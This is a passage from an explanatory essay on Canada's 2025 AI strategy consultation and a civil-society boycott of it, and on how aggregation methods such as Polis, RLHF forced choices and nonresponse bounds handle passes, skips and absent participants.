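That is fewer than six answers per participant out of a possible 26, so nearly four-fifths of the possible answers were missing even among people who took part. Some participants must have answered only questions on subjects they knew. Others may have objected to particular questions or given up. The summary does not discuss these gaps.

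It also doesn't show very clearly who took part. Only 3,146 people answered the question about age, and 245 of them chose "I prefer not to say", so ISED knows the age of about a quarter of its participants. Only 1,860 named the sector they worked in. On a separate web page, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, ISED reports that more than 11,000 Canadians contributed and lists IT, technology and cybersecurity at 35%, without mentioning how few people named a sector. That 35% represents 645 people, but a reader would naturally take it to mean almost 4,000. Among the 3,132 who gave their organization's location, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

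The boycott would have been hard to spot in these figures because ISED had no separate category for civil society. It placed these groups under "other", a category of almost 6% that also included software developers, actors and librarians. The summary therefore doesn't show whether fewer civil society groups responded than usual.

ISED used four large language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes, and took parts of the report's text directly from their output. Staff reviewed the sorting at several stages and aimed for a success rate of at least 90%. The department presents this as a way to report quickly and represent all perspectives. But the summary rarely gives numbers. Readers learn, for instance, that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract AI talent, but not how many did.

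Critics argued that this made opinion look more united than it was. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost complained that the summary flattens conflicting recommendations into "a false consensus". Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, accused the government of omitting things from its account of the results. According to Scassa, Geist ran the task force's reports through two language models and got results that differed from the department's. The difference is weak evidence of deliberate softening, since two models can summarize the same documents differently without anyone intending it.

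BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports a keyword search of the published answers. Language about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. Keyword counts are crude, because someone who writes "privacy" may be praising Canada's privacy law. Still, harms came up almost as often as benefits even though the survey had more questions about growth than about safety. Plenty of critics evidently took part, and the summary records "strong skepticism toward generative AI".

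The summary does not mention that anyone refused to take part. ISED also received close to 300 letters and papers that did not answer the survey questions, and it summarized those from non-governmental organizations as advocating a "holistic, ethically grounded approach". According to Khoo, the signatories had submitted their open letter to the consultation. If ISED filed the letter with these papers, it treated a refusal to take part as another contribution.

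### A rival consultation, and the strategy

The signatories had promised to run their own process, the People's Consultation on AI. *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), by the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a Canadian coalition, announced it on January 21. The organizers supplied background reading, questions for people with different levels of knowledge, and a guide for holding local discussions. The consultation closed on March 23, and a week later the organizers sent the results to the prime minister and other ministers.

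The People's Consultation on AI drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 11,300, because at least 12 of the submissions came from local group discussions and others came from whole organizations, such as the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association, which wanted mandatory human rights assessments of AI systems in the public sector. Still, the turnout was modest for a campaign whose open letter had 275 signatories by then. Even if every submission had come from a different signatory, more than three-quarters of the signatories would have sent nothing. The organizers also finished about eight weeks after February 2, their planned date for publishing the submissions, which fits their claim that they were short of capacity. A less sympathetic possible explanation for the turnout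 is that signing a letter is much easier than writing a submission.

The rival process also had a slant. Its launch announcement was headlined with the claim that AI needed government regulation, so someone who favored light rules was unlikely to feel invited. Marita, whose group contributed, looked through some of the submissions and noticed that many raised similar issues, including regulation, privacy, copyright and the environment.

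In early June, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched the finished strategy. In the foreword to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon cites more than 11,000 submissions and calls the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". The strategy mentions neither the open letter nor the People's Consultation. It does promise things that many signatories had called for, including stronger privacy law and rules on online harms. It also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It does not link any of these decisions to the refusal. It does acknowledge public doubts found in opinion research, and reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

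The government met none of the three demands. It did not extend the deadline for the public, and ISED reports a single set of 26 questions for the whole month. The task force later gained a Black member, a law student, but Scassa attributes this to a different letter, from Black academics who had pointed out that it had none. They made one specific request and did not call for a boycott. One example of each approach is too little evidence to conclude that narrow requests work better than boycotts.

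In hindsight, the later deadline would have caused the government very little difficulty. Solomon had planned to finish the strategy by the end of 2025, which may explain the hurry. But the task force's reports did not come out until early February, and the strategy appeared four months later, so submissions received on February 2 would still have been in time.

ISED's next AI consultation, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), ran longer, from July 23 to September 23, and came with a discussion paper. OpenMedia (2026) took part and welcomed "this participatory process", although its submission also criticized the government's plans for a new regulator. The boycott may have encouraged the department to allow two months, or the department may have been in less of a hurry. OpenMedia's return shows that it had refused to join the earlier consultation without giving up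 on consultations in general.

ISED lists the task force's mandate as complete and a new National Council on Artificial Intelligence as its advisory body from October 2026. In AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, campaigners complained that the council had no clearly designated civil society members, a year after the open letter made much the same complaint about the task force.

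### What a refusal is aimed at

To respond to a refusal, an organizer needs to know what the objector is protesting, because a change that satisfies one objector may not satisfy another.

| Target of the refusal | Example | What might bring the person or group back |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | OpenMedia declining to answer the 2025 survey | New questions, or a way to submit evidence without answering them |
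| The organizer | A Mohawk citizen who will not vote in Canadian elections | A process run by, or jointly with, an authority the person accepts |
| The use of the answers | Reporters Without Borders leaving the drafting of an EU code | Evidence that earlier contributions changed something |
| The technology | Someone who thinks nobody should build chatbots | A real option to recommend not building them |

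In March 2025 Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the group of outside participants helping to draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It complained that the drafts neglected the threat to reliable news and that industry had too much influence. The final code came out in July without the organization's further involvement.

Artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, protested in November 2024 by giving the public access to it. In an open letter, they objected that hundreds of artists were testing the product without pay and improving its image. OpenAI suspended access within hours and said that participation was voluntary. The artists wrote that they did not oppose AI as a tool for making art, so it would be wrong to count them as opponents of the technology.

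Many groups that refuse in protest object to more than one thing. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, a forum that large technology companies had founded, in 2020. It had seen no sign that the partnership changed how its member companies behaved, which is an objection to how its contributions were used. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance and thought the partnership was moving further from that position, so it might have left even if its advice had been put to better use.

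The signatories of the Canadian letter objected to the questions, the organizer's choice of advisers and the likely use of the answers, but they did not reject AI itself. They accepted that it may be useful in specific cases and asked whether its benefits justify the harm to people, the environment and democracy. They also said that they did not all agree on every point, so some may well have wanted much less AI than others. An organizer who treated them all as opponents of AI would lose the chance to win many of them back with a better survey.

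### The case for refusing

*Mohawk Interruptus* (2014), by the anthropologist Audra Simpson, is one of the best-known accounts of refusal as a political act. Simpson studied Kahnawà:ke, a Mohawk community near Montreal where many people do not vote in Canadian elections and some will not travel on a Canadian passport. They regard themselves as citizens of a nation that never gave up its sovereignty. A group that asks a state for recognition accepts that the state is entitled to grant it. People who refuse deny that the state has this authority over them, so it is a mistake to read their low turnout as apathy.

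Taking part in a consultation can involve the same kind of concession. Someone who answers a question about how to speed up the adoption of AI has, to some extent, accepted that adoption should speed up and that the government asking should manage it. But Simpson's account fits most of the Canadian signatories only loosely, because they wanted a longer and fairer consultation from the same ministers and so accepted the government's right to hold one. It fits Indigenous nations much better, as they consider themselves governments and may reject a seat among the "stakeholders" for that reason. AI by All reflects this difference by calling for Indigenous participation in the new council on a nation-to-nation basis, separate from that of civil society.

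In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which an organization points to public involvement to make a project look fair although the people involved had little power over it. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or test products are doing work, often without credit or pay, as the Sora artists complained. In a consultation, the organizer asks for opinions at particular moments but still makes the decisions. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected have real influence.

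If an organizer will use the number of participants as evidence of public support, critics who take part add to that evidence, whatever they write. The foreword to Canada's strategy uses the 11,000 submissions to support the government's approach, although many of the people who wrote them had criticized AI. Scassa noticed a similar problem in the official summary. Respondents had called for "meaningful regulation" and "strict regulation", but the conclusion described a general consensus around certification standards, audits and literacy programs, which Scassa considers mostly soft law. Critics who took part could reasonably feel that the government had counted their participation as support and diluted their views.

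Refusing can also be a way of bargaining. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organization (exit) from complaining to it (voice), and described a boycott as a mixture of the two. Boycotters leave, but they say why and promise to return if things improve. This only works if the organization loses something when they leave. ISED needed many responses and some well-known advisers, and it got both, so the signatories had little to bargain with.

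### The case against refusing

The main practical objection to refusing is that it removes critics from the count. If all the original signatories had filled in the survey, they would have made up less than 2% of participants. Their supporters could have made a bigger difference. If the 3,020 people who answered OpenMedia's survey had also answered the government's, they would have made up about a fifth of the new total, assuming none of them had already answered it.

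A UK consultation on copyright and AI, held from December 2024 to February 2025, shows what can happen when objectors take part in large numbers instead of boycotting. The government said at the outset that it preferred to let developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. This infuriated many writers, musicians and artists, who helped bring the total to more than 11,500 responses. In its progress statement of December 2025, the government reported that 88% of those who used the online survey wanted to require licenses in all cases, while 3% supported its preferred option. In March 2026, it announced that it no longer had a preferred option.

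The comparison has limits. The British survey listed a few policy options, including the one objectors wanted, so it produced a quotable percentage. Canada's open-ended questions gave objectors no such option, and ISED did not count how many people held each view. The British objectors also campaigned outside the consultation, with newspaper front pages, a silent album and repeated votes in the House of Lords, so the survey alone doesn't explain the government's retreat. The 88% describes only people who cared enough to respond, and neither it nor the Canadian keyword counts can be used to estimate national opinion. But after publishing that figure, the government could not easily claim that the public supported its plan.

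The Canadian signatories would have found it harder, but not impossible, to produce a figure like that. It would have been difficult to write an honest summary that left out thousands of answers beginning "I object to this question", and ISED published the full data, so journalists could have counted them.

Leaders may also not speak for their members. OpenMedia describes a community of more than 240,000 people, and several other signatories are large unions or federations. A leader's signature shows that the organization refused, but not that its members had discussed the boycott or would have stayed away for the same reasons. OpenMedia had surveyed its supporters about AI policy, but it did so before the consultation and could not have asked whether to boycott it. Members of all these groups could still respond as individuals, and some probably did. Members may also support their leaders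 more strongly than the leaders realize. An organizer should therefore record a letter like this as the refusal of 41 organizations and their co-signatories, and look for further evidence before attributing it to hundreds of thousands of people.

Groups can combine protest with participation, as OpenMedia did by sending evidence without answering the questions. According to Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*, another coalition called for a civil society council to work alongside the task force. Both approaches put the objectors' views on record, but they also give the organizer something to cite as participation, which the strictest refusers want to avoid.

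### From national policy to rules for a chatbot

A boycott like Canada's would be hard to repeat against most of the exercises AI companies have run. The Canadian government made an open call, so groups could announce that they would not answer. Anthropic recruited participants for its 2023 exercise through a survey company, so civil liberties groups had no invitation to turn down. If a panel member refused on principle, the survey company could invite someone of a similar age and income, and the final sample would look the same as if nobody had objected.

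A ranking task also leaves less room for objections than a government survey. A Canadian who disliked a question about AI champions could write that the government should regulate them instead. Someone who ranks four chatbot replies has to put one first, even if they think the chatbot should not have replied. They can explain this in a comment if the organizer provides space for one, but the comment has no effect unless somebody reads it.

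Objections to the technology itself carry over least well from questions about national policy to questions about a model's specification. A government can ban a use of AI or slow its spread, so "do not build this" is a possible answer to a question about national policy. A specification can tell a model to refuse certain tasks, but a company writes one on the assumption that the system will be built. An objection to building it at all has to go to the company's executives or to a legislature. An organizer who receives such objections in a survey about rules can pass them on and publish how many people made them.

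Complaints about loaded questions, or about how a company will use the answers, apply almost unchanged when the company asks the public about an AI specification. OpenAI chose the prompts for its 2025 ranking exercise and decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt, so a critic could object on the same grounds as the Canadian signatories. But a company has less reason than an elected government to worry about critics, because they cannot vote it out. Customers can put pressure on it by leaving, but people who already avoid chatbots cannot.

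## How do common methods count a pass, a skip or a forced choice?

The Canadian groups refused to take part, but people who do take part also leave some questions unanswered. An *aggregation rule*, the procedure that turns many individual answers into one collective result, has to handle these gaps. Suppose 100 people read a statement about how a chatbot should behave. Sixty agree, 20 disagree and 20 press "Pass". Support is 60% if the organizer keeps the passes in the total and 75% if the organizer drops them. The organizer is interpreting the passes either way. Reporting 60% treats the people who passed like those who disagreed, while reporting 75% amounts to assuming that they would have split three to one in favor, like everyone else.

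Survey analysts also have to decide whether to count people who skip a question in the total. If they do, as Anthropic generally did for the Public Record, each skip slightly lowers the reported share for every answer. A ranking task avoids this choice by not letting anyone pass, but people with no preference then have to make one up, and it looks the same in the data as a real one.

### From votes to opinion groups in Polis

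Huang and colleagues used Polis for the 2023 vote on rules for a chatbot. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021) that the software starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. A cell stays blank if the person never saw the statement, and in a large consultation most cells are blank.

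The software then removes anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, because people with very few votes would otherwise bunch up in the middle of the opinion map it draws next. Small and colleagues admit that the number is somewhat arbitrary. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, calls it a "magic number" in *Minimum Voting Threshold* and says it is sometimes stricter. A pass counts as a vote, so someone who passes seven times stays in, while someone who agrees or disagrees with six statements and then leaves is removed. Nearly 2,000 people joined a Polis consultation in Taiwan on ride-sharing and Uber, but only 1,238 remained after moderators cut the list of statements and the software applied the threshold.

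Next, the software fills each blank with the average of other people's votes on that statement. Principal component analysis then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together. It first subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column, which gives a pass and a blank different effects. If 80 people agree with a statement, 5 disagree and 15 pass, the average is 0.75. After the subtraction, someone who never saw the statement is at 0, which moves them in neither direction. Someone who agreed is at +0.25, someone who passed at −0.75 and someone who disagreed at −1.75. Passing on a popular statement therefore moves a person toward the people who reject it, even if they passed because they didn't understand it.

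People with many blanks still end up too close to the center. To correct this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the center by the square root of C/Cₚ, where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. For someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.7. Small and colleagues call their approach to missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". They also disclose a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as voted on, which nearly canceled the correction in heavily moderated consultations.

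Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into two to five opinion groups, using whichever number separates them best. In 2023 it found two groups.

### How a pass can keep a rule out

To calculate a statement's *group-aware consensus*, the software first estimates the chance that a randomly chosen member of each group would agree with it:

P = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

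It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. A small group can therefore keep a statement's score low by rejecting it, even if everyone else supports it.

The added 1 and 2 are smoothing terms. They give a group in which nobody has voted on the statement a value of 1/2 instead of an undefined zero divided by zero. They also limit the scores of statements with few votes. If five people in each of two groups vote on a statement and all ten agree, it scores 6/7 × 6/7, or about 0.73, instead of 1. With a hundred votes per group, the smoothing hardly changes the score.

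This calculation divides by the number of people who voted on a statement, which includes those who passed but not those who never saw it. Small and colleagues list agree, disagree and pass as the three possible votes and divide by the total number of votes, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the same instruction. By these definitions, a pass lowers the score exactly as much as a disagreement. So Polis treats the same pass as a halfway position when it draws the map and as a failure to agree when it scores the statement.

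Suppose two groups of 100 people each saw a statement. In group one, 80 agreed, 5 disagreed and 15 passed. In group two, 75 agreed, 5 disagreed and 20 passed. The table leaves out the smoothing terms.

| How a pass counts | Group one | Group two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a disagreement | 80/100 = 0.80 | 75/100 = 0.75 | 0.60 |
| As half an agreement | 87.5/100 = 0.875 | 85/100 = 0.85 | 0.74 |
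| Not at all | 80/85 = 0.94 | 75/80 = 0.94 | 0.88 |

Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had enough ideas, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. The statement in the table would fall below the cut-off and be left out of the constitution if passes counted like disagreements, although only 10 of 200 people disagreed with it. It would score well above the cut-off if passes didn't count, and just above it if each pass counted as half an agreement.

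This comparison is slightly unfair, because dropping passes would raise the score of every statement that had any, and the cut-off would rise too. The order of the statements is what matters, but dropping passes can change that as well. For example, a rival statement might have 86 people in each group agree, 12 disagree and 2 pass. With passes in the total, the rival scores 0.74 and ranks above the first statement, which scores 0.60. Without them, the rival scores 0.77 and ranks below the first statement, which scores 0.88. Keeping passes in the total can therefore rank a rule that 24 people reject above one that 10 reject.

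The 2023 scores were close enough for the choice to matter. If two groups agree at the same rate, reaching the cut-off of 0.723 requires 85% agreement in each. The median statement scored 0.70, which requires just under 84%. Participants cast about 139 votes on each statement that survived moderation, so if the groups were of equal size, the median statement could have reached roughly the cut-off if one more person in each group had agreed instead of passing. A statement that nobody opposed would have missed the cut-off if 16% of each group had passed on it.

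Passes were probably less common than in the worked example, though. Huang and colleagues measured how divisive a statement was as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. A statement that everyone passed on would count as perfectly divisive, since the gap would be zero. They therefore also calculated a version that multiplies the score by the share of votes that were not passes, reasoning that a pass indicates neutrality or indecision. The median score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, which suggests that passes made up roughly a tenth of the votes on a typical statement. Their reading of a pass is reasonable for a button labeled "Pass / Unsure", but it doesn't account for people who passed because they objected to the statement's wording.

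Passes also affect which statements people see. Polis shows statements in a semi-random order and gives less weight to those that many people have passed on. If half the voters pass on a statement, its weight is about a quarter of what it would be with no passes, all else equal. This is a sensible way to show confusing statements less often. It works less well when people pass because a subject is delicate, since Polis then collects fewer votes on the statements people find hardest to answer.

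### Filling in votes that nobody cast

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) report in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that participants in the Taiwanese consultation voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 statements, or about 5%. They point out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, a list of the most popular statements can include only the majority's. They looked for a way to choose a short list that represents large minorities, even when each person votes on only a few statements.

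Their basic standard is called *justified representation*. Suppose 1,000 people take part and the list has room for ten statements, or one for every 100 people. Whenever at least 100 people all agree with the same statement, at least one of them must agree with something on the list. This is a modest requirement, since the rest of the group may agree with nothing on the list. A stronger standard requires more for larger groups. If 300 people all agree with the same three statements, at least one of them must agree with three statements on the list.

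Halpern and colleagues proved that meeting even the basic standard can be impractical if the organizer decides in advance which statements to show. For some lengths of list, the number of voters required grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. An organizer who uses earlier votes to decide what to show the next person needs far fewer voters. They also proved that one such method meets both standards with high probability.

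The proof assumes that each new voter is a random draw from the population and answers every statement they are shown, but real participants decide whether to come. If half the population refuses, the guarantee covers only the other half, and the refusers get no place on the list, however many statements they would have agreed on. The model also has no option to pass and records only whether a participant approves a statement. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 participants dislike how the organizer has framed the subject and pass on everything. They have approved no statement in common, so a list that ignores them still meets both standards.

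Past consultations lacked some of the votes that Halpern and colleagues needed to test the method, so they used software to predict each missing vote from patterns in the existing ones. They noted that a live consultation would not need this step because its organizers could show people the relevant statements.

*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) filled the gaps much more harshly, counting all neutral votes and blanks as disapprovals. It used data from 18 Polis consultations, including the Taiwanese one. On average, participants saw 18.2% of the statements, and their answers were 56.3% approvals, 27.3% disapprovals and 16.4% neutral votes.

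They counted every unknown as a no because their method needed a yes or a no for every person and statement. They wanted to choose a short list on which as many people as possible would approve of at least one statement. Treating unknowns as noes gives the lowest coverage a list could have, so a list that does well on these data should do at least as well if some of the unknowns are really approvals. They also distrusted projecting existing votes onto the blanks, because Polis does not choose statements purely at random and, in many consultations, up to a third of voters respond to only one statement, often their own. Since most recorded votes were approvals, projecting them would also have made it trivially easy to find a list that pleased nearly everyone.

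The resulting table is useful for a stress test but would badly misrepresent public opinion. Out of every 100 cells, roughly 10 originally held an approval, 5 a disapproval and 3 a neutral vote, and 82 were blank. The completed table has 90 disapprovals, but participants cast only about 5 of them. Anyone who reuses data like these needs to know which cells a participant filled in.

Changing the scoring formula does not remove the problem. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates together, while the deliberation platform Remesh uses the lowest rate in any group (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, *The Structure of Bridging*). Under Remesh's rule, the statement in the worked example scores 0.75 if passes are included in the total and 0.94 if they are not. Blair and colleagues propose scores that average over many ways of dividing the participants into groups, and in their experiments these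 were much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis score. This is an improvement for statements that people never saw, but their model also counts everyone who does not approve a statement as disapproving of it, so it can't distinguish a pass from an objection.

### When nobody can pass

Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare or rate replies and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. In a typical comparison, a person sees two replies, A and B, and has to pick one. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each reply a score r and assumes that

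P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so that the larger the gap between the scores, the more often people should pick A.

Suppose that 100 people compare the two replies. Forty have a preference, and 30 of them prefer A. The other 60 see no difference and choose at random, 30 for each reply. A wins by 60 to 40, and the formula gives a gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41. If the 60 had passed instead, A would have won by 30 to 10, and the gap would have been ln(30/10), or 1.10. Forcing everyone to choose made a strong preference among 40 people look like a weak preference among all 100.

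The error can also run the other way. If the 60 all pick whichever reply appears first, and that is A, then A wins by 90 to 10 and the gap is 2.20. Recruiting more people who behave the same way would not fix this, but showing the replies in random order would help. Rankings multiply the problem. A strict ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons, so one person who ranks them without caring adds six preferences that don't exist.

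In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the labels used to train AI are not real preferences. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who noticed in the 1960s that many Americans gave different answers when interviewers asked them the same political question again. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People with no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

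Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two datasets of scores that people gave on a 100-point scale. Like a forced choice between replies, a rating requires an answer from someone who may not have one. One person scored the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person rated how harmful two requests were and gave one 100 and the other 0, although both asked for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, in slightly different technical language.

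The researchers found 44 cases where someone rated the same exchange twice and changed their score by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, for example by focusing first on a reply's balance and later on its evasiveness. Only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions do not describe labels in general, because the researchers selected only cases where the score had changed. The classification also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content.

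To measure inconsistency, they compared how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random selections of that person's ratings varied. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. Removing the inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Inconsistency went with a more permissive view, whereas random noise should mostly cancel out.

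The people removed may still have had real views. Someone who has thought carefully and concluded that some privacy requests are harmless and others dangerous will give widely varying scores within that theme, and this measure will count them as inconsistent. In simulations with five raters per request, verdicts changed for 17 requests when the researchers drew only on the more consistent half of raters, but also for 11 when they drew only on the less consistent half. Some of the changes may therefore come from using a narrower group with a different average opinion, whether or not its answers are better. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds may remove valid answers, and that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

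*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods for finding people who answer online tasks carelessly. Most of the careless workers gave answers much like everyone else's, while some of the people with unusual answers sincerely held minority opinions. Under most of the methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without catching careless work any better. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that the standard statistics for agreement between labelers improve when a project removes the people who disagree, so a manager who aims for a high score has an incentive to remove them.

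Filtering by demographic group would not solve the problem either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, race, income and political views explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent people were. This suggests that their filter would not remove an entire demographic group, but it could still remove people who share an opinion. In the harm data, the people it removed were more permissive than those it kept.

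They recommend giving people an "unsure" option and recording how often they use it. This would have separated the 60 indifferent people in the example above from the 40 who cared. But survey researchers disagree about how well such options work. In a 2002 study, the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues compared questions with and without a "no opinion" option and found that offering one did not make the remaining answers more reliable. They concluded that some people with real opinions choose it to avoid the effort of working out what they think.

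### What a "don't know" can hide

Some people also say "don't know" because they would rather not reveal what they think. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999), Adam Berinsky studied American surveys about the racial integration of schools. He modeled who chose to answer together with what they answered, and concluded that some people who opposed integration had said "don't know" instead of admitting it. Polls that left out these answers therefore overstated public support for integration. The same method came closer than the published polls to the result of New York's 1989 mayoral election. David Dinkins, who became the city's first Black mayor, had led the polls by a wide margin but won by about two points.

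The hidden views do not always lean the same way. In *Silent Voices* (2004), Berinsky found that people with less money and education were more likely to say "don't know" to questions about social welfare, and that they would have tended to favor more generous programs. Polls that left them out therefore understated support for welfare. These respondents said "don't know" because they found it harder to connect their interests to the policies in the question, while people in the surveys on integration said it because they were reluctant to say something unpopular.

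Both could happen in a vote on AI rules. One statement the organizers supplied in 2023 was that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities. A participant who disagreed may have passed to avoid seeming callous. Another may have favored the idea but passed because they couldn't see what it would mean for a chatbot. The pressure to hide an opinion is probably weaker on Polis than in Berinsky's surveys, since participants vote on a screen instead of answering an interviewer.

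In the worked example, 0.60 is the right score if all 35 people who passed were hiding disagreement, and 0.88 is right if they would have voted like the rest of their group. An organizer can't tell from the votes alone which score is closer. Replacing the single pass button with separate ones for "I don't understand this", "I have no view" and "I object to this statement" would make many passes easier to interpret, although someone hiding an unpopular opinion could still choose "I have no view".

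## How far can the missing people shift the result?

Someone who passes on a statement has usually voted on others, which gives an organizer something to go on. People who never took part leave no votes at all, and there are usually far more of them. Two things determine how much their absence distorts an average:

error = share of people missing × (participants' average − absent people's average)

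Suppose an organizer asks a random sample of adults whether a chatbot should follow a certain rule. Only 25% respond, and 80% of them favor the rule. If 60% of the nonrespondents would have favored it, support among everyone is 65%, so the 80% figure is 15 points too high. This error equals the 20-point gap between the two groups multiplied by the 75% share who didn't respond.

In a random sample, the missing share is the proportion of people who would not answer if asked. People who were never drawn don't count as missing, because only chance left them out. In an open call, everyone who doesn't take part is missing, including people who never heard about it.

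The error from missing people depends on how many are missing and how much their views differ from respondents' views. If 10% respond and their average differs from everyone else's by 2 points, the error is 1.8 points. If 60% respond and the difference is 20 points, the error is 8 points. An organizer can usually calculate the response rate but not the difference in views. A low rate leaves more room for error, but it does not prove that a result is biased. Raising the rate can even make respondents less typical, as payments did in the Norwegian lockdown survey.

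### The widest possible range

The economist Charles Manski has argued since 1989 that analysts should first work out what they can conclude from the answers without assuming anything about the missing people. In the example, supporters who responded make up 20% of everyone (80% of 25%). If none of the missing 75% favor the rule, total support is 20%. If all of them do, it is 95%. The range is always as wide as the share missing, so inviting ten times as many people would not narrow it if the same proportion refused.

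For a typical opinion poll, the range covers almost every possible result. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the method to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Interviewers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 responded, or about 1.4%. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. If nothing is known about the voters who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from under 1% to over 99%.

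The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar calculation in 1954 but later decided that the errors it gave were too large to be useful. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that researchers who get a wide range should accept that they can't conclude as much as they would like. Cochran's complaint is reasonable if the aim is to forecast an election, since polls with tiny response rates often come within a few points of the result. But the calculation can still test a claim. In the example, the rule lacks majority support only if fewer than 40% of the missing people favor it, which is half the rate among participants. An organizer can then ask whether such a large difference is plausible.

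Anyone who wants a narrower range has to assume something about the missing people.

| Assumption about the missing 75% | Support among everyone |
|---|---|
| None | 20% to 95% |
| They favor the rule no more than participants do | 20% to 80% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them favor it | 42.5% to 72.5% |
| Their support is within 10 points of participants' support | 72.5% to 87.5% |
| They favor it exactly as much as participants do | 80% |

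The assumptions "between 30% and 70%" and "within 10 points" both seem cautious, but the ranges they produce share only one value, 72.5%. In the 2024 poll, a modest assumption changed who was ahead. If the people who didn't respond were up to 10 points less favorable to Trump than those who did, the midpoint of the range for his support was 49.5%.

The answers can't show which assumption is right, so anyone who relies on one has to defend it with other evidence. An organizer who announces that "80% of the public" favors a rule is relying on the assumption in the last row of the table, even if the announcement doesn't mention it. Statisticians often use a milder version called *missing at random*, in which absent people hold the same views as participants who share known traits such as age. Manski considers this rarely credible when people choose whether to respond. Stronger assumptions give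 more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off he calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

Critics who claim that the silent majority would have rejected the rule are also making an assumption about people who gave no answer, and they also need evidence for it. Interviews with people who declined, or a public refusal like the Canadian letter, would be relevant.

### When slightly more supporters than opponents turn up

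In a large country, more than 99% of people are missing whether a thousand volunteer or a million. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, rewrote the error in a way that separates how much data there is from how people came to be in it:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here, f is the fraction of the population that takes part. The spread of opinion, σ, is the standard deviation across the whole population. For a yes-or-no question, σ is 0.5 when the public is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees, in which case it doesn't matter who is missing. The correlation between taking part and holding the opinion, ρ, averages zero in a true random sample.

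Suppose one million people out of 250 million volunteer to vote on a rule, the public is evenly split, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.004, the square root is about 15.8, and the error is 0.005 × 15.8 × 0.5, or 3.9 percentage points, so 53.9% of the votes would be in favor. The usual margin of error for a million people is 0.1 points, so the organizer would be almost certain, wrongly, that a majority of the public favors the rule.

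Meng also worked out how large a random sample, with everyone responding, would be equally accurate:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Here the answer is about 160. The other 999,840 volunteers have added nothing to the accuracy of the national figure.

In this example, a correlation as small as 0.005 means that supporters are 17% more likely than opponents to take part: about 43 of every 10,000 supporters volunteer, compared with 37 of every 10,000 opponents. If that difference persisted, ten million volunteers would still give a result of about 53.9%, but with a margin of error only a third as wide. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

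The correlation from one exercise can't be applied, though, to another of a very different size. If only 1,000 of the 250 million people took part, a correlation of 0.005 would imply an error of 125 percentage points, which is impossible. The ratio between supporters' and opponents' willingness to take part is easier to compare across exercises.

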